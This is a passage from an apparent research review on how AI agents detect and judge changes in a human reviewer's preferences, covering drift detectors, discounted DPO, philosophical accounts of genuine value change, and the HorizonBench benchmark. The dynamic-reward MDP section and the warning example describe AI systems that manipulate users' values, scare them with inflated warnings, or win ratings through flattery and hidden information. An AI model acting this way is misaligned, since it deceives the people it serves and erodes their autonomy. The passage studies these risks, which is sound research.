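Suppose proposals arrive in batches of five nearly identical actions, and the reviewer always treats a whole batch the same way. The reviewer still approves 90% of proposals, so one batch in ten gets five rejections in a row. Five rejections add 6.93 to the sum, enough to cross the middle threshold of 6.9. The detector now raises a false alarm after about 50 decisions on average, instead of the intended 1,000 or more.

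The statistician Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM stays close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data if it calculates the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones. A detector that did this here would count each batch as one decision, but the developers would have to know about the batches first.

Not knowing the new approval rate can delay detection. In the detector designed to detect a fall to 60%, the sum rises on average only if approvals fall below about 77%. If they fall to 80% and stay there, the sum falls by about 0.05 per decision on average, so an alarm depends on a chance run of rejections. With the middle threshold, an alarm takes about 200 decisions on average, compared with about 22 for the fall to 60%.

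Tartakovsky and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know the distribution after a change. One of Lai's solutions was to average the likelihood ratio over many possible new values, so the agent could look for 80%, 60% and everything between at once. His version also saves computing time by looking back over only a limited window of observations. The window has to be long enough to contain the necessary evidence, which may mean hundreds of decisions for a small change.

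### How often does the system expect a change?

CUSUM gives an alarm but no probability that a change has happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate that probability after every observation. Their method assigns a probability to each possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change point.

The method also needs a hazard rate, the probability that a change happens at any given observation. In the simplest version this is constant. If changes come every 1,000 decisions on average, the hazard rate is 1/1,000. After each decision, the software does the following:

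1. For each possible run length, it calculates how likely the new decision was, using only the decisions in that run. If a run contains nine approvals and one rejection, and all approval rates were equally likely beforehand, the next approval has a probability of 10/12, or 83%.
2. It multiplies each run length's probability by this likelihood.
3. It splits each result in two. A share equal to the hazard rate goes to a new run of length zero, and the rest goes to a run that is one decision longer.
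4. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and updates each run's count of approvals and rejections.

With a constant hazard rate, the probability that the run length is zero equals that rate, whatever the latest decision was. The system therefore can't recognise a change when it happens. Evidence for the change appears only over the next few decisions, as probability builds up on short run lengths.

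The assumed hazard rate strongly affects how quickly the system accepts a change. In a simplified case, the system starts out certain that the reviewer approves 90% of proposals and knows that any change would lower the approval rate to 60%. The table gives the probability that a change has happened after several rejections in a row.

| Rejections in a row | One change per 50 decisions | One per 1,000 | One per 10,000 |
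|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 97% | 58% | 12% |
| 7 | 99.8% | 96% | 69% |

After five rejections, one system would treat a change as almost certain, while another would probably attribute the rejections to chance. With enough evidence the two would eventually agree, but an agent that acts on every decision may have to choose before then.

Adams and MacKay chose the rates for their own examples, assuming that a change comes on average every 250 days for Dow Jones share returns (about one trading year) and every 1,000 weeks for British coal-mining disasters. Someone who studies share prices can check such a rate against a long history with many changes. A reviewer who makes 50 decisions a day, 250 days a year, and changes their mind about risk once a year changes only once in 12,500 decisions. Estimating that rate from the reviewer's own record would take years.

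Data from other people could provide a starting value, but the retest studies show only roughly how often preferences really change. A single rate may also be wrong for everyone, because it averages people who change often with people who hardly ever do.

### From the date of a change to its cause

All these methods detect and date changes in the signal, as do machine-learning drift detectors such as DDM and ADWIN. A fall in approvals raises the same alarm whether the reviewer's goal or the channel has changed.

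Some methods also try to identify the type of change. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe procedures that start with a list of possible changes, each with its own prediction of what the data will look like afterwards. They raise an alarm when one type explains the data clearly better than "no change" and every other type. This works well if, for example, one fault makes a machine's measurements too high and another makes them more variable.

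The procedure can't distinguish a change of mind from the effect of the redesigned screen in the earlier example. Both produce the same decisions, so collecting more decisions doesn't help. The procedure would need a second signal that the two affect differently, such as the reviewer's estimates of how likely a command is to lose data.

The date of a change can also help explain it. At 50 decisions a day, CUSUM could probably date a fall from 90% to 60% to within a day or so, and the developers could check whether they released a new screen then. If they did, the screen is the obvious explanation, although the reviewer may instead have been reacting to news of the deleted database that morning.

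Without a second signal or a record of releases, the agent can judge the cause of a shift in approvals only from its prior expectations. Suppose the company changes its screens once a month, the reviewer changes their mind once a year, and both have the same effect on approvals. The odds are 12 to 1 that any given shift came from the screens. An agent that always attributed the shift to the screens would be right 12 times out of 13 but would miss every change of mind.

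## How do learning systems detect drift and update their model of a person?

An agent that learns from a reviewer's decisions can also predict each decision before it arrives. If its predictions get worse, its model of the reviewer may be out of date. Most drift detectors in machine learning track prediction error for this reason, and an alarm usually triggers retraining. But predictions can also get worse when the reviewer hasn't changed, because the cases have become harder to predict.

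### Riskier proposals or a stricter reviewer?

In the earlier example of virtual drift, or input drift, approvals fell from 90% to 60% because routine proposals became rarer. The mix of proposals, *P*(*X*), changed, but the reviewer's standard, *P*(*Y*|*X*), did not.

Approvals would also fall to 60% if 80% of proposals were still routine but the reviewer began to reject a quarter of those and every risky one. This is concept drift, because the same proposal now gets a different answer.

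If a detector is meant to notice changes in the reviewer but monitors only the proposals, it raises a false alarm when the mix of proposals changes and misses a change in the reviewer's standard. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tested this kind of detector on real datasets with artificial changes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of changes found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1 when the change shuffled the order of the input features, and 0 when it gave one class of examples a different label.

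A system that monitors its prediction errors can detect when a reviewer becomes stricter, but riskier proposals can produce the same errors. If an agent always predicts approval, its error rate rises from 10% to 40% in either case.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) separates the two by training a pair of classifiers to guess whether a record is old or recent. For the reviewer, one classifier would receive only the proposal and the other would also receive the decision. If the first does better than chance, the proposals have changed. If the second does better than the first, similar proposals now lead to different decisions. When old and new proposals barely overlap, the software reports that it can't compare them. For example, if a reviewer previously judged only text edits, the old records don't show how they would have judged database deletions.

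On simulated data, this method missed no changes and raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but it needed 500 to 1,650 examples to detect a change. That would take two to seven working weeks at 50 decisions a day. Like any detector of concept drift, it also can't distinguish a person's change of mind from the effects of a redesigned screen.

Telling input drift from concept drift can avoid a lot of unnecessary labelling. In one of Oda's tests, retraining after the rule changed raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. After input drift alone, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

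### Comparing errors with the best past record

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a simple rule called DDM, the drift detection method. If a model has made *i* predictions with an error rate of *p*, the standard error is

**s = √(p(1 − p) / i)**

The software remembers the values of *p* and *s* from the moment when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when

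**p + s ≥ lowest p + 2 × lowest s**

and declares drift when

**p + s ≥ lowest p + 3 × lowest s**

When errors reach the second threshold, the system discards the old model and trains a new one on the examples collected since the warning. If errors fall before reaching that threshold, it treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

Suppose the agent's error rate has been 10% for 1,000 decisions and jumps to 40%. If errors arrive at exactly these rates, DDM declares drift after about 66 more decisions. After 10,000 stable decisions it would take about 200, because the long record dilutes the new errors. An agent using DDM would therefore be slower to notice a change in people it has served longer. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, criticises DDM for this slowness.

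The error rate only has to rise by about two standard errors to trigger an alarm, rather than three, because the current *s* is on the left of the inequality. The software also checks after every example, which makes false alarms more likely. Oda found that DDM raised alarms in 80% of runs in which nothing had changed. Gama and colleagues had reported no alarms on census data collected at a single point in time, where they expected no drift.

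### Comparing two parts of a window

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than *ε*, it drops the oldest results and tests again. One version of the threshold is

**ε = √(ln(4n / δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁**

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, *n* is their total, and *δ* controls the risk of a false alarm. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length in advance.

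With *δ* = 0.002, ADWIN would detect the jump from 10% to 40% errors after about 88 decisions if the stable record had 1,000 decisions, and after about 94 if it had 10,000, so a longer record hardly delays detection. CUSUM needed only about 22 decisions for the same change, but its designers had to specify both error rates beforehand. After a record of 10,000 decisions, ADWIN would need about 920 more, or nearly four working weeks, to detect a jump from 10% to 20%.

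### Sudden, gradual and recurring changes

The reviewer's standard might change overnight, or the reviewer might apply a new standard to a growing share of proposals over several weeks. The standard might also keep returning to an earlier level, as when the reviewer is stricter at the end of every quarter.

The benchmark with artificial changes included sudden and gradual versions of the label change. ADWIN found 47% of the sudden changes and 27% of the gradual ones, while DDM found 21% and 78%. ADWIN therefore seems better suited to sudden changes, but DDM's higher detection rate for gradual ones is less useful because about 19 in 20 of their alarms in the gradual tests were false. A detector called SEED was more balanced, finding nearly 60% of each kind, and 23% of its alarms for gradual changes were correct.

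*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and also found gradual changes harder to detect. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked highest for finding changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly.

DDM performed quite differently in the two benchmarks. One reason may be that Iovine and colleagues used default settings, while the other researchers tuned each detector. The results also depend heavily on the prediction model. On one dataset, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms with one prediction model and 1,408 with another. A false-alarm rate from a published benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often DDM would misjudge a particular reviewer.

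ADWIN and DDM don't identify a recurring standard as a repeat of an earlier one. Oda's method can compare any two periods, and on data from an insect sensor it correctly matched three separate periods with similar conditions.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that drift detection is ill-posed because the result depends on which stretches of data the software compares. In its example, an average rises in steps from 0 to 10. Comparing the first half of the record with the second gives a difference of about 5, which describes neither the start nor the end. In practice, nobody knows when the true changes happened, so nobody can check most drift alarms.

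Better predictions don't prove that a detector found a real change, since frequent retraining helps whether or not the change was real. On a dataset of electricity prices, repeating the last correct answer was right 84.8% of the time, while a standard classifier was right 82.4% of the time with a drift detector called DDM and 76.3% without it. Repeating the last answer can work well when cases close together in time resemble each other, but a model of a person that did this would treat every passing mood as a new goal.

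### Forgetting old decisions

A system can also update its model without detecting drift, by using a sliding window that keeps only the latest decisions, say the last 1,000. A shorter window adapts faster but gives noisier estimates.

Recency weighting lets old evidence fade instead of dropping it all at once. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.95 per day, yesterday's decisions count 95% as much as today's, and decisions from two weeks ago count about half. The cost is that the system learns from less data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally precise average:

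**effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)**

For a long record, the effective sample size is (1 + *γ*) / (1 − *γ*), which is 39 days when *γ* = 0.95. At 50 decisions a day, that is 1,950 decisions, so an approval rate of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the same discount applied after every decision instead of every day, the effective sample would be 39 decisions and the standard error about 4.8 points.

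### Discounting old comparisons in language models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. It normally gives old and new comparisons equal weight, so a change in people's preferences looks like random labelling errors. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add a discount to make what they call non-stationary DPO. For comparisons made at times *t*, with the present at time *T*, the training loss is

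**loss = − sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)**

**h = τ × log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − τ × log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))**

Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model. The number *h* is high when training has raised the preferred answer's probability more than the rejected one's. The logistic function *σ* turns *h* into a predicted probability that the person prefers that answer, and *τ* sets the scale. Setting *γ* to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

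In one experiment, the researchers spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps with *γ* = 0.95, which gives an effective sample size of about 3,850 by the formula above. One automatic scoring model chose the preferred answers up to a set time, and a different one chose them afterwards. When the two models' labels mostly differed and the switch came late, non-stationary DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods without a discount. It also did better when preferences changed gradually, and matched ordinary DPO when nothing changed.

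These results come from artificial changes, and in one set of tests the researchers calculated *γ* from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. The theoretical guarantee also requires a known limit on how much preferences change in total. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. On simple simulated data, though, final accuracy was stable for values of *γ* between 0.5 and 0.9, so a rough guess may often be good enough.

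### A bad week and a change of mind

Suppose the reviewer has approved 90% of 10,000 proposals and then approves 60% for five working days. The reviewer may have been sleeping badly and return to 90% afterwards, or may have thought carefully about the risks and stay at 60%. The table shows the agent's estimate of the approval rate, assuming 50 decisions a day, a constant mix of proposals, and approvals at exactly these rates. The DDM row is for an agent that always predicts approval, and the ADWIN figures are approximate.

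| Update rule | Day 5, both cases | Day 20, after a bad week | Day 20, after a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 decisions | 82.5% | 82.5% | 60% |
| Discount of 0.95 per day | 83% | 87% | 71% |
| DDM | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| ADWIN | 69% | 87% | 62% |
| Correct estimate of the lasting rate | 90% or 60% | 90% | 60% |

DDM adopts the considered change fastest, but it also treats the bad week as a new standard and discards about 40 working weeks of evidence. The discount does less damage after a bad week, but its estimate is still 11 points too high 20 days after a real change. Non-stationary DPO with this discount would weight comparisons the same way.

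On day 5, each rule gives the same estimate in both cases because the decisions so far are identical. Changing the window or the discount changes both estimates by the same amount. An agent that relies on decisions alone can only wait, and how long it should wait depends on how long this reviewer's bad spells usually last.

Keeping old models makes mistakes easier to reverse. If the agent has stored its 90% model, it can compare how well the old and new models predict the latest decisions. If the two models start at even odds, about 13 decisions after the bad week would typically favour the old one by 20 to 1. Stored models would also help with a reviewer who becomes stricter every quarter, just as T5's original decoder became useful again when his signals partly returned to their earlier pattern. Bifet, Read and colleagues take a simpler approach in *Efficient Data Stream Classification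 via Probabilistic Adaptive Windows*, keeping some older examples alongside the recent ones.

### Listening for a stated change

A reviewer who is rejecting more proposals could explain why on the first day, which would settle whether their goals have changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* describes PAHF, a system that keeps written notes about each user and updates them from what the user says. Before acting, it looks for a relevant note and asks a question if the request is still ambiguous. After acting, it accepts corrections. A language model checks whether each correction contains personal information and, if so, merges it with a similar existing note or adds a new one.

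One of the system's prompts has a language model look for explicit signs of a changed preference, such as "changed my mind about" or "used to like X, but". The prompt excludes new information and conditional preferences, such as liking something when tired.

The researchers tested PAHF on simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. The table shows how often each version chose correctly afterwards, without further feedback.

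| Version | Household robot, 40 users | Online shopping, 20 users |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| PAHF, with both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the robot test, the version that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Its old notes made people's preferences seem clear, so it stopped asking and kept bringing them drinks they no longer wanted. After preferences changed, corrections provided most of the benefit, and adding questions made little difference.

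The simulated users were unusually explicit about their changes. One said it had "completely flipped" its preferences and named the drink it now wanted. If a reviewer announces a considered change this clearly, the system could adopt it after a single correction, whereas the discount in the earlier table would take weeks to reflect it. If the reviewer only rejects more proposals without comment, there is no statement to extract with the prompt.

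When the reviewer is having a bad week, whether the system registers a changed preference depends on how they word their feedback. "I'm exhausted, so only show me simple changes" describes a condition, and the prompt should not count it as a changed preference. "I've changed my mind, no more deletions" does count, even if the reviewer is only having a bad day and hasn't considered it for a month. The PAHF paper acknowledges that its method doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback, and suggests that future systems ask the user about conflicts. The agent could stop proposing deletions immediately, keep the old note, and ask the reviewer after two weeks whether the new rule should stay.

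## What makes a change of values genuine?

When a reviewer writes "I've changed my mind, no more deletions", the agent learns that their goal has changed, but it can't tell from the message whether the change is the reviewer's own. They may have read about another firm's lost database and thought it over, or the agent may have frightened them by attaching a long warning to every deletion. Keswani and colleagues call changes that an AI system should follow "legitimate" and those it might ignore "illegitimate", and argue that developers need to understand what caused a change before they can respond to it properly. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell the two apart, mostly while asking what it takes for people to govern themselves.

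### Endorsement on reflection

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. A person has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition if they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College contrast two of his cases. The unwilling addict acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. The "wanton" has no second-order volitions, so he has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

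By this test, a newly cautious reviewer has genuinely changed if they want caution to guide their decisions. If they reject deletions out of a panic they would rather not feel, the change isn't their own, even though they make the same decisions as a reviewer who wants to be cautious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes two problems for views of this kind. The first is that someone could brainwash a person into endorsing a desire as well as having it, and on a strict version of the view it doesn't matter where the endorsement came from. The second is a regress. If a desire needs a second-order desire behind it to count as the person's own, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order one.

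According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt responded to the regress by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to their "satisfaction" with a motive, meaning they feel no restlessness or resistance towards it. This ends the regress but makes the problem of brainwashing worse, since successful brainwashing leaves no resistance.

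People may also not identify with their own considered judgement. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't recognise herself in doing so. A system that relied only on her conclusion could miss what she wants.

### Accepting how the change came about

To deal with brainwashing, John Christman includes a desire's history in his test of whether it is authentic. The person has to be able to look at how they came to have the desire without wanting to reject it. They needn't have chosen it, since people don't choose many of their traits. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes a version in which a desire is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it when reflecting in a variety of circumstances. The reflection can be hypothetical, but it must be free of manipulation.

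Suppose the agent's warnings became three times longer in March, although deletions were no riskier than before. The reviewer is then shown the old and new warnings side by side. Their change of values fails Christman's test if they conclude that they overreacted, but passes if they say they should have had the longer warnings from the start.

It is hard to say which influences would spoil the reflection itself. For example, teachers and propagandists both repeat themselves and choose what to leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very hard to distinguish reasoning that supports self-government from reasoning that undermines it without already assuming an account of self-government.

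### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined preferences that people adapt to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was suspicious of such preferences because the lack of options shapes them without the person noticing. That isn't true of someone who deliberately learns to enjoy a simpler life, or someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country. A preference that came from experience shouldn't reverse merely because the options change.

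An AI agent could produce sour grapes by misreading its user. If it wrongly stops proposing deletions, the reviewer clears out old records by hand for a year and may come to say they never wanted automatic deletion. The agent's mistake would then have created the evidence that seems to confirm it. Proposing a few deletions again would help show whether the reviewer holds this preference because the proposals stopped.

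But adapting to fewer options isn't always a defect. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, cites research showing that people often overestimate how badly illness or injury would affect their well-being. Many people with new disabilities live better than non-disabled people expect. Their options did shape what they now value, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss their contentment. Elster's test is therefore better used to decide which changes of values to examine more closely than to decide which are genuine.

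### Can one self judge another?

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for anyone who wants the earlier self to approve a change in advance. Her best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one would change what you care about. Vampires may all recommend it, but the change itself could explain their enthusiasm. Paul thinks some real choices, such as having a first child, have the same structure.

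This is less of a problem for the reviewer, who has worked with both a high and a low tolerance for risk and can compare them. It becomes serious when a change is large and hard for the person to reverse.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should take the values of their past, present and future selves into account, much as a group combines the values of its members:

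**value of an option = sum of (weight of each self × that self's score for the option)**

Suppose a reviewer would have scored automatic deletion at +20 last year, would score it at −40 today, and would probably score it at +10 next year. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 4 − 20 + 3 = −13. Today's score outweighs the other two, so the agent should stop deleting.

The scores have to be on a common scale, which is hard to arrange between selves, as it is between people. An AI system that can influence the person can also change the result by changing a future self. If the system's persuasion would raise next year's score from +10 to +60, the total becomes +2 and deletion wins. To prevent this, someone would have to exclude future selves that the system had improperly created, which already requires a test of genuineness.

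### When an earlier wish conflicts with a present one

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a case in which a person's earlier and later selves both have a strong claim. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while healthy, had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, from which antibiotics would probably save her.

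Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, thinks we respect people's choices to protect their capacity to shape a life according to their own convictions. The reason can't only be that people know their own interests best, since we let them smoke even when they agree that smoking is bad for them. A person with serious dementia has lost the capacity Dworkin describes, so a directive she signed while competent keeps its authority.

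Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is competent when he begs, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if we are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin would withhold it. The later regret is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on whether the man was competent when he changed his mind.

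The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains a distinction Dworkin added in a 1993 book, between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in pleasant experiences, and serving them is pointless once the person can no longer enjoy those experiences. Critical interests are in having what one values come about, and they can outlast the person's awareness of them. For example, it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake. Dworkin thought that honouring the directive serves Margo's critical interests in the same way.

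Dresser argued in 1986 that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the patient as she is now. She also questioned whether a patient who has changed so much is still the same person. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard advance directives that hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Her later work adds that healthy people are bad at predicting what life with dementia is like, and that patients may have forgotten the values behind their directives.

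In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She argues that having values and being able to act on them are separate abilities. A patient may still care deeply about her family but be too confused to plan a visit, and other people can plan it for her. On this view, her present values have authority for as long as she has any.

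Carter applies Christman's test to the case and argues that the right person to consult is the present Margo with the ability to reflect added, rather than the healthy Margo, who didn't know what her later life would be like. Because the present Margo is steadily content, Carter thinks she would be more likely to reject the directive than her present life. To the objection that a Margo who could reflect might care again about the shape of her whole life, Carter answers that she now shows no sign of such a concern. This answer is weak because dementia could have removed her ability to form the concern, in which case she would show no sign of it now even if she would have it once she could reflect.

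Carter would still honour the parts of a directive whose reasons hold. If Margo refused resuscitation because it often breaks frail patients' ribs and rarely works, her present contentment doesn't affect that reason. Honouring a directive this way requires people to record their reasons, which would also help an AI agent. If a user says "no deletions until the backups work" rather than just "no deletions", the agent knows when to ask again instead of following the instruction indefinitely.

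Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo because she has dementia. They would presumably both follow the present wish of a competent person. Carroll and colleagues describe a less clear case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to ignore that and order fast food. Dworkin's view of the competent Jehovah's Witness suggests ordering the food, since people may act against their own better judgement. Carter's view could favour refusing if Alice has only a passing craving that she would later disown, as might an alcoholic who has given his partner the key to the wine cooler.

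### Modelling values that an AI system can change

An assistant may also have caused the change it has to judge. Carroll and colleagues represent this by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions made in sequence. An MDP consists of possible states of the world and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total reward.

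A dynamic-reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state *θ*, which includes anything in them that affects how they evaluate outcomes, such as values, beliefs and moods. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change *θ*:

**probability of what comes next = P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)**

**reward = R_θ(state, action, next state)**

The model therefore has many reward functions, and somebody has to decide which one to use for scoring each step. The choice matters a lot for Bob from the earlier example, who rates the first push towards conspiracy theories at −100 and each later one at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. Scoring each push by Bob's values at the time gives a total of −100 + 100(*n* − 1) after *n* pushes, so converting him scores higher than doing nothing from the third push onwards. Scoring every push by his final values makes even the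 first one count as +100, while scoring by his initial values would protect him.

Relying on a person's initial values fails in another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would dislike living as a poet. His initial values imply that the assistant should get him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

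Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment.

| Notion | What scores the AI's actions | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Their values at the end | Converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | Their values at the start | Can lock in old values, and pushes Derek into poetry |
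| Natural shifts reward | The values they would have had without the AI | Can still push Derek, and gives up on helping people improve their values |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current values, one step ahead | Can favour clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still push Derek |
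| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could reach must rate the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Permits only doing nothing in Bob's case |

Existing recommender systems that maximize clicks are close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on human ratings can resemble final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

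Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. It removes the incentive to convert Bob under real-time reward, but a system that looks only one step ahead may show clickbait that gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead would avoid the clickbait but might restore the incentive to convert Bob.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the person's possible values and how its actions would change them. Even so, their model can't identify which values should count, so better data about people would not settle that question by itself. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having answered the question.

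### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They accept that AI systems will influence people and propose constraints on that influence. One constraint, reflective endorsement, requires the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their values at the end, to stay below a limit. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because a converted Bob would be satisfied.

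A second constraint, bounded influence, is meant to prevent that. It compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It limits both the difference at any one time and the sum of the differences over the whole period. Suppose the limits for the reviewer's risk tolerance are 20 points at any one time and 1,000 points in total, adding up the daily differences. An accurate safety briefing that lowers their tolerance by 30 points would break the first limit, while frightening warnings that keep it 10 points lower for 100 days would break neither.

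Another constraint forbids a system from increasing people's factual errors. This would rule out false warnings, but a warning can be frightening without being false. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate if someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, where the effects also depend on how people influence each other.

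### Evidence that AI systems influence people

AI systems can affect people without arguing with them. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what an algorithm showed them shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, before the 2018 US election, people randomly chosen to lose access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarized and reported higher well-being. Neither experiment shows how much an AI system changes what people want, because the first measured expressed emotions rather than values, and the second took away friends' posts as well as the algorithm that ranked them.

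Christman's test is hard to apply to influence through a news feed, because people may never notice the influence. Even if they learn about it and keep the attitude it produced, that may be because they accept how the attitude formed or because the explanation didn't undo the influence.

Random assignment can show how much a system changes people on average, but not which individuals it changed. Suppose 30% of reviewers become more cautious with short warnings and 45% with long ones. If long warnings never make anyone less cautious, they caused the change in a third of the newly cautious reviewers who saw them (15 out of 45), but the developers can't tell which reviewers those are.

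### What a system could check

Each test suggests evidence that an AI system or its developers could collect, and each kind of evidence has its own weakness.

| Test | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | On a calm day, the reviewer gives reasons for wanting caution to guide their decisions | People can invent good reasons afterwards, and manipulation can supply them |
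| Accepted history (Christman) | The reviewer stands by the change after seeing what influenced it | The record may be incomplete, or the influence may survive the explanation |
| Sour grapes (Elster) | The preference persists when missing options return | A habit can persist too, and a genuine change may reverse for new reasons |
| Several selves (Paul, Pettigrew) | The reviewer approves both before and after the change | The earlier self may not understand the change, and the change may produce the later approval |
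| Competence (Dworkin) | The reviewer is alert and the new view fits their long-held values | A sensible change of mind can look out of character |
| Present contentment (Dresser, Carter) | The reviewer stays satisfied for months | They may not know what they are missing |
| Independence (Carroll and colleagues) | Similar reviewers change as much without the agent's influence | The agent may have helped by providing accurate information |

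A reasonable test for a competent reviewer combines Christman's test with Elster's. A change is genuine if the reviewer would keep it knowing what caused it and with the old options available. Someone who panicked would probably fail, but someone who became cautious after an accurate briefing from the agent would pass, so the test allows for learning from an AI system.

A skilled manipulator could still produce a change that passes this test, as the autocomplete experiments suggest. The test must therefore also require that the agent did not cause the change by deceiving the reviewer or hiding its influence. Developers can check much of this by comparing the warnings in the agent's records with the actual risks, without working out what the reviewer really thinks.

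## How well do AI assistants recognise a changed preference?

An assistant must notice that a person's values may have changed before it can check whether the change is genuine. The reviewer might only mention in conversation that another firm has lost its production database, without announcing a new view. A human colleague would probably guess that the reviewer had become more wary of deletions, or would ask.

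### Changes that users imply but don't announce

Li and colleagues used HorizonBench to test whether AI models make this kind of inference. It contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant. An average history has about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a 400-page book. Some life events change a user's preferences, and the researchers used their survey of real people to set how often this happens. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although later conversations sometimes show it.

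One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. A fire damages the restaurant, other events follow, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies that all suit the situation. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day, and one of the wrong ones tells an inspiring story, which she would have preferred in September.

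The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. On average, the models did slightly worse on questions about changed preferences (25.1% correct) than on those about unchanged ones (27.9%), but most of the difficulty had little to do with change.

On average, the 25 models chose the outdated preference in 29.2% of their wrong answers. All of them were above 25%, the rate expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options. But almost all of this excess comes from the 981 questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, for which the average was 38.2%. The average was 25.7% for the questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated and 24.6% for those Gemini 3 Flash generated, both close to 25%.

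### Why the scores are so low

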